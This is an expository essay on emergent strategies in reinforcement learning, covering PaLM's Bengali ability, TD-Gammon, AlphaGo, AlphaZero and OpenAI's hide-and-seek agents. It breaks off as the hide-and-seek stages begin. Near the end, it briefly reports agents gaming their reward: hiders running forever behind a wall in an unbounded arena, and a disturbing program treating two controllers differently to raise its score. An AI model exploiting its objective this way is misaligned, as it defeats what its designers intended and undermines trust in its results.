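# Unanticipated strategies in reinforcement learning without human data, and what they show about emergence

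## What counts as emergence, and the objection from training data

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring the results of its actions and making it more likely to repeat those that raise the score. Researchers have used the method for decades to train game-playing programs and control robots, and more recently to train language models. Some of these programs start without any record of how people act, such as past games, demonstrations or text. A few have still learned effective strategies that their designers did not expect. The best-known examples are DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and OpenAI's simulated hide-and-seek players, which learned to use boxes and ramps as tools.

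Both cases come up often in arguments about "emergence" in AI. A sceptic can argue that a language model learned a surprising behaviour from its training text, but this objection doesn't apply to a program that was never given any text. It is less clear how much follows from this difference, partly because "emergence" has several meanings and partly because behaviours can come from sources other than human data.

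### Two meanings that people run together

The better-known meaning of emergence concerns model size. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025, a survey of the idea across the sciences). Three-digit addition is a standard example. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80% (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, *Large Language Models and Emergence*, 2025).

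Researchers still dispute whether such jumps are real. Rylan Schaeffer, in an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, attributes them to harsh scoring. An exact-match test treats an answer that is off by one digit as no better than one that is off by a billion. Suppose a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability 0.3, and larger models do so with probabilities of 0.6 and then 0.9. Accuracy per digit improves steadily, but the chance of getting all four digits right goes from under 1% to 13% to 66%, so the ability seems to appear suddenly on a chart of whole answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still defines emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly past some threshold of size, though it also reports this objection.

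In the other meaning, an ability is emergent if nobody explicitly trained the system to have it, whatever the system's size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some writers apply the word to everything a language model picks up implicitly while learning to predict text. It is easy to slip from one meaning to the other. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, starts from the definition by size and then lists the fact that the trainer never specified these abilities as one reason to care about them. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) describes popular usage as a blend of the two, in which a bigger model suddenly shows skills that nobody taught it. But an ability can meet one definition without meeting the other. A skill can jump with size even when the training text is full of examples of it, while a behaviour that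 nobody trained for can grow slowly in a small system.

From here on, emergent behaviour means behaviour that nobody trained for: nobody demonstrated it to the system, and nobody rewarded it as such.

Complexity scientists would reasonably object to that choice. For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence requires that a system reorganise so that a simpler description predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics describes water without tracking molecules. On their view, surprising output is never enough, and one has to find the new organisation inside the system. The narrower definition used here concerns only where the behaviour came from, not how the system is organised internally.

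### The Bengali case

In April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* ran a report on Google's AI work. According to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, the narrator said that one Google program had adapted on its own after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google vice president, added that with very little prompting the program "can now translate all of Bengali".

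The program was PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, answered within days. BuzzFeed News reported that she pointed to Google's own paper on PaLM, according to which Bengali made up 0.026% of the training data. PaLM's training set held 780 billion tokens (words and fragments of words), so even this small share comes to roughly 200 million tokens of Bengali.

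Google then narrowed its claim. A spokesperson said that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali text and had claimed only that nobody had trained it to translate. The year before, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had made the stronger claim on stage that PaLM had never been trained on parallel sentences in Bengali and English.

People with access to PaLM's training data could check that claim, and in May 2023 Briakou, Cherry and Foster, two of whom listed Google addresses, published a check in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*. They ran a language tagger over the data to find passages that mix English with another language, then used a second program to match sentences with the same meaning. They found more than 30 million translation pairs across 44 languages, including 43,046 for Bengali. Even if many of these were false matches, the claim that the model had "never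 seen parallel sentences" could not be right. They treat their totals as a lower bound because the method missed translated words and phrases shorter than a sentence, and any pair that did not involve English.

In its simplest form, the training-data objection is that the behaviour looked emergent because nobody had checked what was in the data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) raises the objection again about a newer finding, that a language model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples can start to misbehave in unrelated matters. It urges researchers to explain the effect from the training data and from how the model already represented such data, instead of treating the model as a person.

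Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, generalize the objection. They count at least four uses of "emergent" in research on language models, one of which means "learned from the training data", the opposite of what most people take the word to imply. They argue that to prove a model has a property it wasn't trained for, someone would have to show that nothing in the training data could have been the basis for the output. Outsiders cannot do this for commercial models whose data are secret. Rogers and Luccioni think nobody could do it for open models either, because the field had no method for relating a given output to the amount and kind of evidence in the training text. New test questions don't help much, since they may closely resemble old ones. They conclude that there was no evidence of emergent properties in this sense, and that learning from the data should be the default explanation.

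This seems right as a rule about the burden of proof. It is weaker as an explanation of any particular behaviour, because finding examples in the data does not show that they caused the behaviour. To test whether they did, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without the translation pairs they had detected. For a model with 1 billion parameters, removing the pairs lowered scores for translation into English from well-represented languages by 7.4 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with a human translation. With 8 billion parameters, the loss was about 2 or 3 points. They did not repeat the experiment on the full model, so although PaLM certainly had Bengali translations to learn from, how much it needed them is unknown.

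### Learning from reward

A system that has no human data at all avoids this whole argument. To see what it learns from instead, it helps to have the basic vocabulary, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out in its opening chapter. An agent (the learner) interacts with an environment (everything else). At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent chooses by means of its policy, a function that gives the probability of taking each action in each situation. A reward function attaches a number to what happened. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected total as large as possible:

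V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s is a situation, a is an action, R is the reward, and E is an average over the randomness in the policy and the environment. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no reward before the end of the game, so individual moves are not graded.

Next-word prediction and learning from demonstrations, by contrast, both use answers that people supplied in advance. In next-word prediction, the training text contains the word that somebody wrote, and each adjustment makes that word more probable. Manyika's example on *60 Minutes* was "peanut butter and", which people usually follow with "jelly". In learning from demonstrations, an expert drives the car or plays the game, and the system learns to do what the expert did in each situation.

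When an agent learns from reward alone, nobody shows it a good action, so it has to stumble on one before training can make that action more common. It has to explore, because a policy that only repeats what has worked so far will never find anything better, but it also has to use what it finds instead of trying things at random forever. In games, many systems practice through self-play, against current or earlier copies of themselves, so their opponents improve as they do. "Learning without data" is a misnomer, since a self-play system may train on millions of games, none of them played by people.

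### Three ways in

So a behaviour can enter a system through human data, the reward or the environment. DeepMind's robot footballers, which appeared in the same *60 Minutes* broadcast, used all three. Engineers used motion capture, a form of human data, to help teach the control program to move like a human. In the match, the robots were rewarded only for scoring. The environment contained a ball, a pitch and other players. Raia Hadsell, who led the robotics research, said the players at first all chased the ball "like a gaggle of 6-year-olds". Later they passed and blocked opponents for one another.

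Motion capture can explain the robots' stride, but it explains their passing poorly, since the narrator describes it only as a way to teach the robots to move. Even if the engineers had discarded the recordings and the robots had learned everything from scratch, including how to walk, there would still have been two possible sources for the passing.

The reward is one way designers influence what an agent learns. They can reward a behaviour directly, for example by giving a point for every completed pass, but they can also encourage a behaviour without quite noticing. Many systems discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor such as 0.99 for each step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* works through an example in which a prize of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. An agent trained this way will tend to hurry because of the discount factor its designers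 chose, even though nobody demonstrated hurrying or explicitly rewarded it.

The other source of structure is the environment. An agent rewarded only for getting out of a maze with a single exit will eventually learn the route, without copying anyone or being rewarded for individual turns. The layout of the maze already determined that route. Krakauer and colleagues use the term "knowledge-in" emergence for systems whose complex behaviour comes from complex inputs or a complex environment. They contrast it with the "knowledge-out" emergence of physics, where simple parts following simple rules produce the complexity. They class language models as knowledge-in systems because of the vast amount of text that goes into them. A simulated world full of movable objects could be a source of structure in much the same way.

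Removing human data therefore rules out the objection that the system copied a strategy from people. A critic may still object that the designers built the strategy in through the reward or the environment, and answering that objection requires examining both.

### Four properties that get confused

Claims about emergence tend to combine four properties. Rogers and Luccioni quote a typical claim from a 2021 report, which described a skill of the language model GPT-3 as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". The quotation makes two claims, one about how the model was trained and one about what people expected, and each rests on separate evidence.

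Determining whether a behaviour was absent from PaLM's training data took a large search. No search is needed for a system trained without human data, because it starts with no human examples to copy.

Whether anyone rewarded the behaviour as such is a fact about the reward function, and the hardest of the four to establish. Reinforcement learning keeps behaviour that raises the score, so in a loose sense it rewards every useful behaviour it keeps. A workable test is whether the reward can be computed without detecting the behaviour. For example, a reward for goals does not reward passing as such, because goals can be counted without detecting passes. Some will think this test counts too much as emergent. Krakauer and colleagues contrast engineered systems with a quartz crystal, whose electrical response to pressure was never a target of "design, learning, or selection". By that standard,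 any strategy that training selected because it won games looks less emergent.

Calling a strategy "unanticipated" is a modest claim, because it describes only what the designers expected at a particular time. Google's staff seem to have been sincerely impressed by PaLM's Bengali, although Bengali was in the training data. Rogers and Luccioni observe that if developers' ignorance were enough for emergence, the great expense of training a language model would go towards finding out what is on the web. Their example is ChatGPT's plausible but often illegal chess moves, since the web is full of chess games.

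Whether a strategy is new to human practice depends on history. A program that learns chess by self-play may arrive at an opening that people have played for centuries, even though the opening was absent from its data and not itself rewarded. Conversely, a designer who rewards a simulated robot for a gait that no animal uses may get a gait that is new to the world but is exactly what the designer rewarded.

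Emergent behaviour, as defined above, needs only the first two properties, absence from the data and absence from the reward. It doesn't have to be surprising or novel, though surprise and novelty get the headlines. The *60 Minutes* broadcast presented PaLM's Bengali and an AlphaZero chess strategy "no human had ever seen" as two examples of machines teaching themselves. The most basic question about the Bengali was what was in PaLM's training data, and that question doesn't arise for AlphaZero because it learned without human games. Rogers and Luccioni make the same distinction in passing when they say that new knowledge for a language model has to come from sources that people made, "unlike in chess and Go".

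Systems trained without human data are a useful contrast because they cannot have learned their strategies from human examples. No one has been able to rule out that explanation completely by searching a web-sized training set. With these systems, researchers can study what reward and environment can produce without human data. The comparison is harder with language models trained by reward, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025), because they begin reinforcement learning only after learning to predict an enormous amount of human writing.

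## Board games, 1992–2018: from TD-Gammon to AlphaZero

Board games suit learning without human data because their rules fit in a short program, a computer can play itself as often as its hardware allows, and every game ends in a result that can serve as the reward. The first striking success was TD-Gammon, a self-taught backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro of IBM built in the early 1990s.

### TD-Gammon

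Backgammon players race their checkers around a track in opposite directions, moving as the dice allow. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to its start. The dice and the choice of moves allow several hundred continuations at every turn, so looking many moves ahead, as chess programs did, is impractical. A strong program instead needs a good way of scoring positions.

Tesauro trained Neurogammon, a neural network, on a database of expert backgammon games, and it won the backgammon event at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. Besides the position of the checkers, the network received some hand-made "features", numbers that Tesauro computed from the board because experts considered them important. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) reported a network that learned instead from the outcomes of games against itself.

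The new network took a position and estimated who would win. To choose a move, the program scored every position it could legally reach and took the best one, for both sides. Its weights, or parameters, started out random, so early games were aimless and could drag on for thousands of moves, where people need 50 or 60. After each move, a formula adjusted the weights:

w_{t+1} − w_t = α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) Σ_{k=1…t} λ^{t−k} ∇_w Y_k

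Here w is the weights, Y_t is the estimate at move t, and α is a small step size. ∇_w Y_k is the direction to change the weights to raise the k-th estimate, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a correction affects earlier estimates. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 0.55 to 0.70 in one move, the formula changes the weights so that the earlier position will score higher next time. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y_{t+1}, and over many games these results influence the estimates for progressively earlier positions.

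In the first experiments the network received only the number of checkers at each location. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, found it "rather surprising" that the network learned much at all. Within a few thousand games it was hitting enemy checkers and trying not to expose its own. After 200,000 games the best of these networks, which used no expert games or hand-made features, played about as well as Neurogammon.

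Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to the input. Every numbered version of TD-Gammon had them, so the results of those versions should not be credited to learning from scratch. The features contained no games and recommended no moves, so they count as designer input and not as human data, but they did carry human ideas about what matters in a position. TD-Gammon 1.0, which learned from self-play, was much stronger than Neurogammon, which had the same features but learned from experts.

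TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three world-class players in 1991, a respectable result. Version 2.0, with more training and a short lookahead, lost 7 points over 38 games. Version 2.1 played 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, and lost by one point.

TD-Gammon also changed how experts open the game. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", or moving a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. This leaves the checker exposed, but if the opponent misses it, the player can quickly build a strong position. TD-Gammon's analysis, which Robertie published in 1992, favoured "splitting" the two rearmost checkers by moving one of them from the 24 point to the 23 point. A few top players tried the split and did well in tournaments, and by 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament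 play.

The analysis was a "rollout", in which a program plays out each candidate position thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. TD-Gammon played both sides, so its own weaknesses could have biased the results. The tournament results are an informal but independent check. TD-Gammon's preference for splitting counts as emergent in the sense used here, because nobody had trained it on examples of splitting and its reward depended only on how games ended.

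Tesauro suspected that backgammon was unusually well suited to learning by self-play. The dice force a program into varied positions and help bring every game to an end. Without dice, a program might keep to a narrow range of positions and learn a poor strategy that works only against itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. He thought games without chance would need randomness from some other source.

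### AlphaGo and move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture enemy stones. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves. DeepMind's AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, learned from human games as well as self-play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reports that DeepMind first trained a network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. The network picked the human's move 57% of the time.

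DeepMind then improved a copy of this network through self-play until the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. A second network, the value network, learned to predict a game's winner by training on 30 million positions from the improved copy's games against itself. During a match, AlphaGo combined its networks to search through possible continuations. The search worked better when its candidate moves came from the original network, which imitated people, even though the copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because human choices cover a wider range of promising moves. Human data therefore shaped every search AlphaGo made, as well as its early training.

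AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked so strange that commentators suspected a mistake, but it later proved decisive. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the move "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used". In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, explains that this figure was AlphaGo's own estimate of the chance that a player would choose the move. It is not an observed frequency, and a network's estimates for very rare events can be rough.

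AlphaGo could play a move that it rated so improbable for a human because its search scored each move on both that probability and the average evaluation of the positions the move led to. The probability determined which moves the search tried first, but its influence shrank as the search returned to a move. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* infers that move 37 must have had a very high evaluation to overcome its low starting probability. That evaluation combined the value network's estimates with the results of quick simulated games played to the end.

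AlphaGo, the program that played move 37, began its training with games played by human experts, as DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) stated ten years after the match in *From games to biology and beyond*. People often cite the move as invention without human data, partly because of the publicity around it. The Google Arts & Culture story sets the move beside a statement by Hassabis that the "final version of AlphaGo" learns the game "from scratch", a description that fits a later program.

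So the training-data objection partly applies. AlphaGo probably didn't copy move 37 from anyone, since the network trained to imitate people gave it a very low probability. But the evaluation that favoured the move came from a program first trained on human games, and we can't tell from the match whether it would have found the move without them. DeepMind gives the same 1-in-10,000 figure for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him win, so a move can be that unusual for people and still be one that a person finds.

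### How AlphaGo Zero learned

DeepMind removed human games from AlphaGo's training in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and received only the rules, the recent positions of the stones and a reward of 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier programs that learned Go by self-play had reached a weak amateur level.

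AlphaGo Zero used a single network, (p, v) = f_θ(s), with weights θ. For a position s, the network produced p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate between −1 and 1 of the result for the player whose turn it was. Before training, both outputs were useless.

The program improved on these outputs by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds up a tree of possible continuations and puts most of its effort into the promising branches. For every move a in a position s, the tree stores P(s,a), the network's probability for that move; N(s,a), the number of times the search has tried it; and Q(s,a), the average evaluation of the positions that followed. Each simulation has three steps:

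1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a), and repeat until reaching a position that is not yet in the tree. The bonus is U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)), where the sum counts all the tries of all moves in that position and c sets how much to explore.
2. Run the network on the new position to get its move probabilities and its value v.
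3. Go back up the path, adding one to each N and updating each Q with the new value.

"Monte Carlo" refers to random sampling. Older programs evaluated a position by playing random or semi-random games from it to the end, but AlphaGo Zero instead used its neural network's value estimate, v.

In training, the program ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then turned the visit counts into probabilities π, so that a move with three quarters of the visits got a probability of about 0.75. For the first 30 moves it chose at random according to π, and after that it played the most visited move. DeepMind also mixed noise into the network's probabilities at the root of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search had some chance of trying any legal move. Tesauro had expected games without dice to need artificial randomness of this kind.

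After each game, every position in it became a training example made up of the position, the search probabilities π and the final result z. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c′‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The third, multiplied by a small constant c′, discourages large weights so that the network doesn't just memorise its examples.

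Because the search looks ahead, π usually favours much stronger moves than the network's first guess p. Training moves p towards π, and the improved network makes the next round of searches stronger, which yields better training targets. This resembles learning from demonstrations, except that the stronger player the network imitates is the same network with a search added. Each round consisted of 25,000 games. A new network was used to generate games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game trial against the current best.

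### A worked example

The search can come to favor a move that the network rates as unlikely. Suppose a position has only two legal moves, A and B, with network probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Every position reached through A evaluates to 0.1, and every position reached through B evaluates to 0.5. The constant c is 1, and an untried move has a Q of 0, as in AlphaGo Zero. On the first simulation both bonuses are zero, and the tie goes to A.

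| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Visits to B | Score of A | Score of B | Tried next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.3850 | 0.1500 | A |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.2679 | 0.2739 | B |
| 31 | 30 | 1 | 0.2706 | 0.6392 | B |
| 175 | 30 | 145 | 0.5054 | 0.5045 | A |
| 1,600 | 94 | 1,506 | 0.5000 | 0.5013 | B |

For 30 simulations the search tries only A. A's bonus shrinks with every visit while B's slowly grows, until the search tries B for the first time. The evaluation returns 0.5, B's score rises sharply, and the search chooses B for the next 144 simulations. After that it returns to A only occasionally.

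The 1,600 simulations give π = (0.06, 0.94), almost the reverse of the network's 0.95 and 0.05. The second term of the loss is 2.82 with the network's original probabilities and would fall to 0.22 if the network matched the search exactly. Even if training only moved the probabilities to 50–50, the next search of this position would reach B on its second simulation instead of its thirty-first.

By the same arithmetic, if B's starting probability were 1 in 10,000, this search would need about a million simulations before trying it. But if A evaluated to −0.1 instead of 0.1, the search would try B after about a hundred, because an untried move counts as 0 and A would score lower. These numbers don't apply to move 37, since the 2016 program had different settings and many more moves to choose from. They do suggest why DeepMind added noise during self-play, where a good move can't become a training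 target if the search never tries it.

### What the human games contributed

DeepMind trained the first version of AlphaGo Zero for three days, on 4.9 million games of self-play. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version by 100 games to 0. The match alone is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because the network design had also changed. Silver and colleagues tested the design separately by training old and new kinds of network on the same games. A newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and combining AlphaGo's two separate networks into one added about another 600. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about three games in four.

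A second experiment isolates the effect of the human games much better. DeepMind trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves in human games from the online server. On a separate set of professional games, it predicted 54.3% of the moves, against 49.0% for the self-taught network. Although the human-trained player predicted professional moves more accurately and was stronger at first, AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

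AlphaGo Zero chose the same move as the professional 49.0% of the time, although it had never seen a human game. A random choice among 250 legal moves would match less than 1% of the time. A program can therefore reproduce a great deal of human behaviour without copying any of it, simply because it is solving the same problem as people. If DeepMind had kept the training data secret, a sceptic could easily have taken that level of agreement as a sign that the program had learned from human games.

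This experiment compares pure imitation with pure self-play, so it doesn't test whether self-play works better when it starts from human games. The closest test of that is a match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Master had the same network design, learning algorithm and search method as AlphaGo Zero, but DeepMind started its training on human games. DeepMind trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, on 29 million games of self-play, and it beat Master by 89 games to 11.

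Master also kept some hand-made features and the older simulated playouts, so the margin cannot be attributed to the human games alone. The match does show that a program could surpass Master's strength without human games, though it needed search to do so. The larger AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search. When its network played without search, choosing the move to which it gave the highest probability, its rating was only 3,055, slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui in 2015.

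### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. AlphaGo Zero's network had estimated the chance of a win, but chess games can end in a draw, so AlphaZero's network estimates an average result, with a draw counting as 0. DeepMind stopped using rotated and reflected boards as extra training examples because chess isn't symmetrical in that way. It also dropped the 400-game trials and instead updated a single network continuously.

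The settings were otherwise almost identical across the three games. DeepMind used the same learning method for all of them but trained a separate network for each. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

AlphaZero trained on chess for about nine hours. Reports at the time often highlighted that it overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after only four. That speed was due in large part to hardware, since DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the training at about 44 million games, 20 million of them in the first four hours.

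In its first match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, with a fixed minute per move. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind reported a longer test in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. The conditions were closer to a tournament's, with three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one equipped with a strong library of opening moves. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero, though this was not the version DeepMind had trained for 40 days.

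AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. Stockfish scored positions using features and weights that people had chosen and tuned, including a value for each piece, while AlphaZero used only its network. AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Repeated training runs reached similar strength, so the result wasn't due to one lucky run. Researchers still disagree about how much the rules, search and network design that DeepMind supplied contributed to AlphaZero's success.

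### Old knowledge and new moves

People already knew much of what these programs learned. Go players have many standard corner sequences, called joseki, which experts regard as fair to both sides. AlphaGo Zero played five joseki that are common in professional play during its three days of training, and Silver and colleagues tracked when each first appeared in its games.

The program abandoned some of the corner sequences it found. After 10 hours of training, it most often played a weak one. After 47 hours, its most frequent choice was an invasion at the "3-3 point", three lines in from both edges, which professionals also play. It later moved on to a variation that professionals had not known. A person could have learned the invasion from existing games, but the new variation could only have come from self-play.

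AlphaGo Zero also learned in a partly familiar order. After three hours it grabbed stones greedily, as human beginners do, and after 19 hours its games showed a grasp of influence and territory. TD-Gammon had similarly picked up simple rules such as "exposed checkers are bad" long before it learned how the value of a point depends on the rest of the board. Ladders were an exception. These are chases in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group, and they can run across the entire board. They are among the first things that people learn about Go, but AlphaGo Zero handled them properly only much later in training, which Silver and colleagues found surprising.

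The 2017 paper lists the 12 most common human chess openings, each of which appears in more than 100,000 games in an online database. AlphaZero found all 12 and played each one often at some stage of its training. In shogi, it often played only one of the two most common human openings. It rarely played the other, departing from it on the first move.

AlphaZero's style attracted more attention than its openings. Chess players count "material" by giving each piece a value, and treat the side with the higher total as ahead. In several published games, AlphaZero gave up pieces for an advantage that helped it only much later. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, quote the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who admired how the program's pieces "swarm around the opponent's king with purpose and power". The shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu remarked that AlphaZero would move its king to the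 centre of the board, against shogi theory, and still keep control.

The sacrifices pass the previous section's test for emergence, because a program can compute who won without checking whether either player gave up a piece. AlphaZero's developers gave it no set value for a knight or any other piece, so it had no fixed values that counted against a sacrifice.

It's harder to say how new the sacrifices were. They were unusual for a chess engine, but human players have always made them. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, was pleased to find a style "much like my own", and Sadler compared the games to the lost notebooks of some great player of the past. Both were praising the program for resembling the best human chess. DeepMind also gathered these expert opinions for an announcement. Sadler and his co-author Natasha Regan had at least studied thousands of the games, but the announcement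 includes no count of how often AlphaZero sacrificed pieces compared with grandmasters.

Silver and colleagues show how AlphaZero's search developed in one position from the first of the selected games against Stockfish. On its 30th move, AlphaZero considered pushing a pawn to c6 but eventually pushed a different one to d5. They show the search tree at stages from 100 simulations to a million, with visits shifting between branches as evaluations come in, as in the two-move example above.

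### What human players took up

The clearest case of people adopting a machine's idea is in backgammon, where a standard opening play went out of use within about three years. The early evidence from Go consists of individual games. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes two opening ideas that professionals had begun to try by April 2017. One was to invade the corner at the 3-3 point early in the game. Textbooks advised against this because the usual follow-up gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out some of the usual exchanges, which kept most of the territory and conceded less influence. At least one professional had already copied the idea in an official game.

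The other was a new line in the "Magic Sword", a notoriously complicated family of corner sequences. AlphaGo gave up access to the outside in return for territory, a trade most players would have refused because it gives the opponent a powerful wall. Kim Jiseok, one of South Korea's top professionals, played the line in a tournament and won the game. The following month, Ke Jie of China placed an early stone on a 3-3 point in his match against AlphaGo, and DeepMind (2017) described him as "playing it at its own game".

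All of this comes from DeepMind, which had an interest in showing AlphaGo's influence. It establishes that leading players tried the new moves, but a handful of games can't show how widely the moves spread or whether they made anyone stronger. The world champion Shi Yue told DeepMind that AlphaGo had "transformed" Go, and Zhou Ruiyang, another professional, thought that players had "more or less" all felt its effect. Measuring that effect would require a count over many professional games from before and after 2016.

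These examples also came before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. Baker and Fan note that the version of AlphaGo behind them had originally trained on human data and usually played standard corner sequences. Players were therefore learning from a program that had first learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero's later results make it less likely that those games were essential. It trained without any human games, and still came to favour an invasion at the 3-3 point for a time before replacing it with something new.

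The 2018 announcement does not show that AlphaZero had changed how grandmasters played chess. Regan thought the program "could be a powerful teaching tool", and commentators had used its analysis during that year's world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana. Researchers later tested more directly whether AlphaZero had anything new to teach grandmasters by searching its network for concepts these players could learn.

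## Tool use in hide-and-seek, 2019

In chess and Go, a program chooses from a list of legal moves, so AlphaZero could only make moves its designers knew were possible. A simulated physical world has no such list. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI put agents into a world of loose boxes and ramps and rewarded them only for how well they hid or searched. The agents learned to build forts, to climb into them, and eventually to ride on top of the boxes.

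### The game and its reward

The game takes place in a flat arena inside MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of solid objects. Each team has one to three agents. The arena has immovable walls and rooms, whose positions change from game to game. It also contains ramps and boxes, and some of the boxes are elongated. An agent can push itself in any direction, turn, grab and drag a nearby object, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

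A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers can't move, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena. The agents receive the positions and speeds of the objects and players in view rather than images, and they receive nothing about those out of sight.

No one scores during the preparation phase. At each later step, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. A hiding team that stays out of sight for all 144 scoring steps scores 144. If a seeker sees the team for 44 of those steps, it scores 100 − 44 = 56. Agents also lose points for going too far outside the play area.

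A program can compute the reward from the agents' positions and lines of sight, without checking whether anyone has touched a box. The reward function therefore does not directly reward building or climbing, by the test from the first section.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprises from AI research, explains the origin of the penalty for leaving the area. In early versions the arena had no edge. Hiders learned to grab a movable wall and run backwards forever, holding the wall between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. The researchers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty. So one term of the reward did come from watching the agents, although it ruled out a strategy and didn't point to a new one.

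The agents began with random behaviour and learned by self-play. All of them used the same network weights, but each acted on its own observations and its own memory. OpenAI trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For each action in a batch of recent games, PPO estimates the advantage A, which is how much better things turned out than a forecast made at the time. It then changes the policy to increase

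L = E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

Here ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps ρ within the stated limits. The constant ε is small, typically 0.2. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.10 and worked out well. Raising the probability to 0.12 increases L, but raising it further does not, so a few lucky games can't change the policy drastically.

### Opponents as a source of new tasks

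A few months earlier, in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) had introduced the term "autocurriculum" for what OpenAI was hoping to see. They imagine a one-player version of Go in which the player has only black stones and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a learner that has found this plan has nothing left to learn.

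When agents compete, each good strategy gives the opponent a new problem to solve, and the opponent's solution gives the first agent another. Leibo and his co-authors at DeepMind call the resulting sequence of tasks an autocurriculum. They claim only that the tasks may grow more complex "under certain conditions".

The condition matters because learners can also set each other useless tasks. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which one program disturbed the joints of a simulated robot while two others tried to control it. The disturbing program received a higher reward when the gap between the two controllers' scores was larger, which was supposed to lead it to tasks that were hard but possible. Instead, it seemed to tell the controllers apart, pushing hard against one and only lightly against the other. The researchers never fully worked out how it did so.

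### Six stages

In hide-and-seek the autocurriculum ran through six stages.

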